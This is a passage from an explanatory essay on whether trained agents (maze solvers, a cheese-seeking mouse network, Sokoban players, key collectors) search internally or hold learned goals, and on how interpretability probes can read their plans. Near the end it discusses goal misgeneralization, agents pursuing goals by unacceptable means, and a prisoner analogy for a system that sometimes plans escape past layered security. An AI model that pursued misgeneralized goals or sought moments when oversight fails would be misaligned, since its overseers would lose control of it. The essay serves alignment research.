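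The writer's best attempt at a criterion was that the system has a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful. As the writer said, this is only a necessary condition for danger. It also doesn't distinguish systems that search from those that don't, because a program that sharpens photographs has a vast number of possible outputs and needn't compare any of them. The writer also suggested a spectrum of competence, with the worrying behaviour starting somewhere along it. That is sensible, but it makes competence the concern, whether or not it comes from search.

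Another commenter gave a better reason to care, which is that a heuristic works only while the patterns it relies on hold, whereas a system that searches can work out a new course of action when its surroundings change. Suppose a new wall blocks the usual corridor to the red door. Breadth-first search finds another route if there is one, but a rule such as "follow the corridor that leads towards red" may take the agent up to the wall and leave it there. Search can also fail, for example when the planner's map is wrong, but we should expect a searching agent's skill to extend further beyond the training mazes.

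The error comes from the training data in both systems. Search affects how well the maze network pursues red doors, but it doesn't explain why the network learned to pursue them.

A real network shows how hard it is to separate searching from not searching. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short report on work at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a network that learned to mark the path between two points in 9 by 9 mazes. The researcher ran it on a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output after each round of computation. The network seemed to fill the dead ends first, then work back along the corridors, pausing at each junction until only one branch was still open. It continued until only the correct path was left.

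This method never compares two routes, but it finds the same path as breadth-first search would, because these mazes have only one possible path. The report calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for us to learn much from it about more capable optimizers. The description of the algorithm is based on pictures from a single maze. Even so, the example shows that an observer who sees only the finished routes can't tell which method a network used.

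### Inside the corner-cheese network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines in detail the network of one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze.

The researchers first tried to predict when the agent would go to cheese placed elsewhere. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided at some square and the cheese lay outside its training region. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using three distances in each maze. It correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes held back from the fitting. Always predicting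 "yes" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the formula made about 38 per cent fewer errors.

The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which. The result also fits a single mechanism in which the cheese attracts the agent more strongly when it is close by or near the corner. Neither explanation requires the network to compare routes.

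The researchers next inspected the network for signs of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese's position. The researchers then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most probable move at the dividing square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, although they seem to carry some other information too.

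In one experiment, the researchers changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one value in one channel to +5.5 at the position corresponding to another part of the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and sometimes it didn't work at all.

They measured the effect by calculating the average probability per step that the agent would walk to the chosen square without a wrong turn. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a constant probability of 0.695 per step, an agent would walk directly to a target ten steps away less than 3 per cent of the time, though it might still get there after some wrong turns. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network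 must also track the cheese.

The researchers also measured how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. When they made a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network had a single, simple setting for how strongly to pursue each goal, both raising and lowering it should have changed the agent's behaviour.

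These edits may change something more like the agent's beliefs than its goal, by making the network respond as if there were cheese at a spot where there is none. The researchers report that subtracting the cheese difference often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving cheese at a given spot, which supports this reading. An edit that made the mouse seek some other kind of object, wherever it was, would be a clearer change of goal.

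The study shows that the network tracks the cheese and that this information helps steer the agent. It doesn't identify any step at which the network compares possible routes. One of the researchers has argued that the network doesn't represent a reward function internally and optimize it, and offered to bet on the question.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of learned planning in a gridworld comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. An agent that reacts only to what is nearby will therefore fail many levels.

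Most of this research studies the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The version in these studies has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in planner or model of the game, but making it wait a few steps at the start of a level improves its success rate, as if it used the extra computation to plan.

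*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a search generates several possible plans, evaluates where they lead and selects the best. A network could have a plan without searching, much as a person can follow a memorised route.

To look for a plan, the researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a particular fact from a network's internal values. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box from each square, with over 90 per cent accuracy for pushes up to 50 steps ahead. The researchers then altered the internal values so that the probe would give a different direction. The agent's move changed to match in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if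 the agent would follow at least one alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

The network therefore had a plan and used it, but evidence of search was harder to find. The researchers looked for a value attached to each plan and couldn't find one. Extra thinking time also didn't help more on levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't choose between plans by comparing their values.

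Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read the evidence more favourably. They used similar probes to draw the network's plan as arrows on the board and watched it develop. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first planned a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. They compare this process to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

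To test whether the plan affects behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and edited its plan to favour the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. In another 200 levels, where the agent chose between two routes for a box, the edit worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random edits of similar size had average success rates of 4 to 34 per cent.

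Probes can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so it is better to read the mechanism from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for much of the network. They found that many channels each stand for movement in one direction. A high value at some square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

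1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each piece by a few squares at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target, and turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

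The researchers then wiped what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Most of the analysis covers one network, but the same main components appeared in four others trained with different random seeds.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They argue that the network has an internal planning process and a learned value function, which they identify with the strength of the values in the path channels. A year earlier, several of the same researchers reported that they could not find a value for each plan or a mechanism for choosing between plans. The newer study is more convincing about the mechanism than about the values, because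 it shows competing paths and the connections through which one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed those connections, both paths stayed active.

The case for an explicit objective is weaker. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a 16-step route should be worth 0.6 less than a 10-step route, but the path channels don't record length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between the learned value and the training reward. But the missing penalty also suggests that the agent's apparent preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process and isn't represented as a value anywhere.

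Whether a race between paths counts as scoring them depends partly on what "scoring" means. The network does generate alternatives and select among them, unlike Barnett's wall-following key collector. It is less clear whether the network contains an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which is a standard separate enough from the planning that someone could replace it and have the network plan for something else. The training also wasn't meant to produce a wrong goal. The levels had no deliberate proxy, so the agents mostly planned towards what the reward favoured.

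*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computation and memory that a network could use for a better direct policy. When those resources are fixed, *gradient descent*, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, should therefore have no special tendency to produce search, though it may favour other kinds of goal-directed control. The Sokoban results show that something close to search can emerge anyway, at least when the network can repeat its computation and a hasty move can ruin the level. Hoarding keys never ruins a level in this way, so a key collector probably has less need to search.

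### Mazes written as text

In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues planned to train small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on mazes written as text. Each text would list which squares connect to which, followed by the correct path. They thought the model might discard dead ends, explore several paths in parallel, or rely on heuristics such as memorised stretches of corridor. One test they proposed was to change the size or type of maze, since a model that searches should cope better with the change than one that relies on heuristics.

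They also warned that sophisticated search may be hard to tell from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes, and that small models may be unable to learn search at all. The plan contains no results about search or objectives. Bush and colleagues cite a later paper by Ivanitskiy's group among studies of what networks represent. They distinguish those studies from their own work on whether a network plans.

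The internal values of the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, which sometimes picked up useless keys, also contained some information about its future moves. They trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from these values. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using values from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using values from afterwards. For longer sequences, the earlier values were more informative. Using them, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

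This is evidence of a rough plan, but the decoder doesn't show whether the model compared that plan with others. The evidence that the model uses the information is also weaker than in Sokoban. When Arghal and colleagues replaced internal values with those from an altered maze, the model's choice of moves changed only if they replaced the values in every layer at once. Unlike the mouse, a language model can also compare routes in its written reasoning, which would still be a search even if no single set of internal values contained it.

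The model received its goal in the prompt. The map that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed from its internal values showed roughly where the goal square was but, as with the mouse and the cheese, representing a location doesn't by itself amount to having the objective of reaching it.

### The key collector and the practical worry

Both teams that trained key collectors studied only the agents' behaviour, so neither study shows whether a key collector searches internally. The 2021 agent had no memory, but that doesn't rule out search, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a kind of feedforward network.

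An experimenter could adapt the Sokoban methods to test whether the agents plan, by training a probe to predict which keys and chests an agent will visit and in what order. Suppose that in a key-rich level, before the agent moved, the probe predicted a route through all the surplus keys and then to the last chest. If editing the agent's representation of that route also changed where the agent went, the hoarding would be part of a plan. If the probe could predict only the next key, a reflex would be more likely.

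One commenter on Barnett's post argued that even occasional search matters, and compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but never looks for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security and each is 90 per cent reliable, the chance of holding Carol is

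$$1 - 0.1^5 = 0.99999.$$

The calculation doesn't apply to Alice or Bob, because either of them can look for a moment when all five layers fail together. For the guards, Bob is much more like Alice than like Carol, even though he spends most of his day as Carol does. A system could therefore be dangerous in the way a planner is even if heuristics explain most of what it does.

Shah replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on how anyone defines mesa-optimization. It requires only that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective, inferred from its behaviour, does not. Shah and colleagues later defined goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour too. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals can differ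 from the reward that shaped it.

Search can also cause trouble even when the objective is right. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mesa-optimizer might pursue the correct objective by unacceptable means. For example, a prediction system might make its own prophecies come true. An agent that only follows familiar heuristics is less likely to come up with a new method.

Shah thought the definition matters most for choosing a remedy. If a network contains an explicit objective, researchers could try to find it in the weights and check that it is the right one. This won't work if the apparent goal is spread across many heuristics. The networks examined so far support Shah's doubts about finding an objective more than the hope of reading one from the weights. In the mouse, the information about the cheese was spread over at least 11 channels and some unidentified parts of the network,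 and in the Sokoban agent the preference for short routes was not represented separately.

Researchers have found agents' plans more easily than their goals. In Sokoban, they could read the agent's intended pushes from individual channels of its network well before it made them. With a similar readout for a key collector, designers could see that it was about to fetch seven useless keys, even if they never found out whether collecting keys was its goal.
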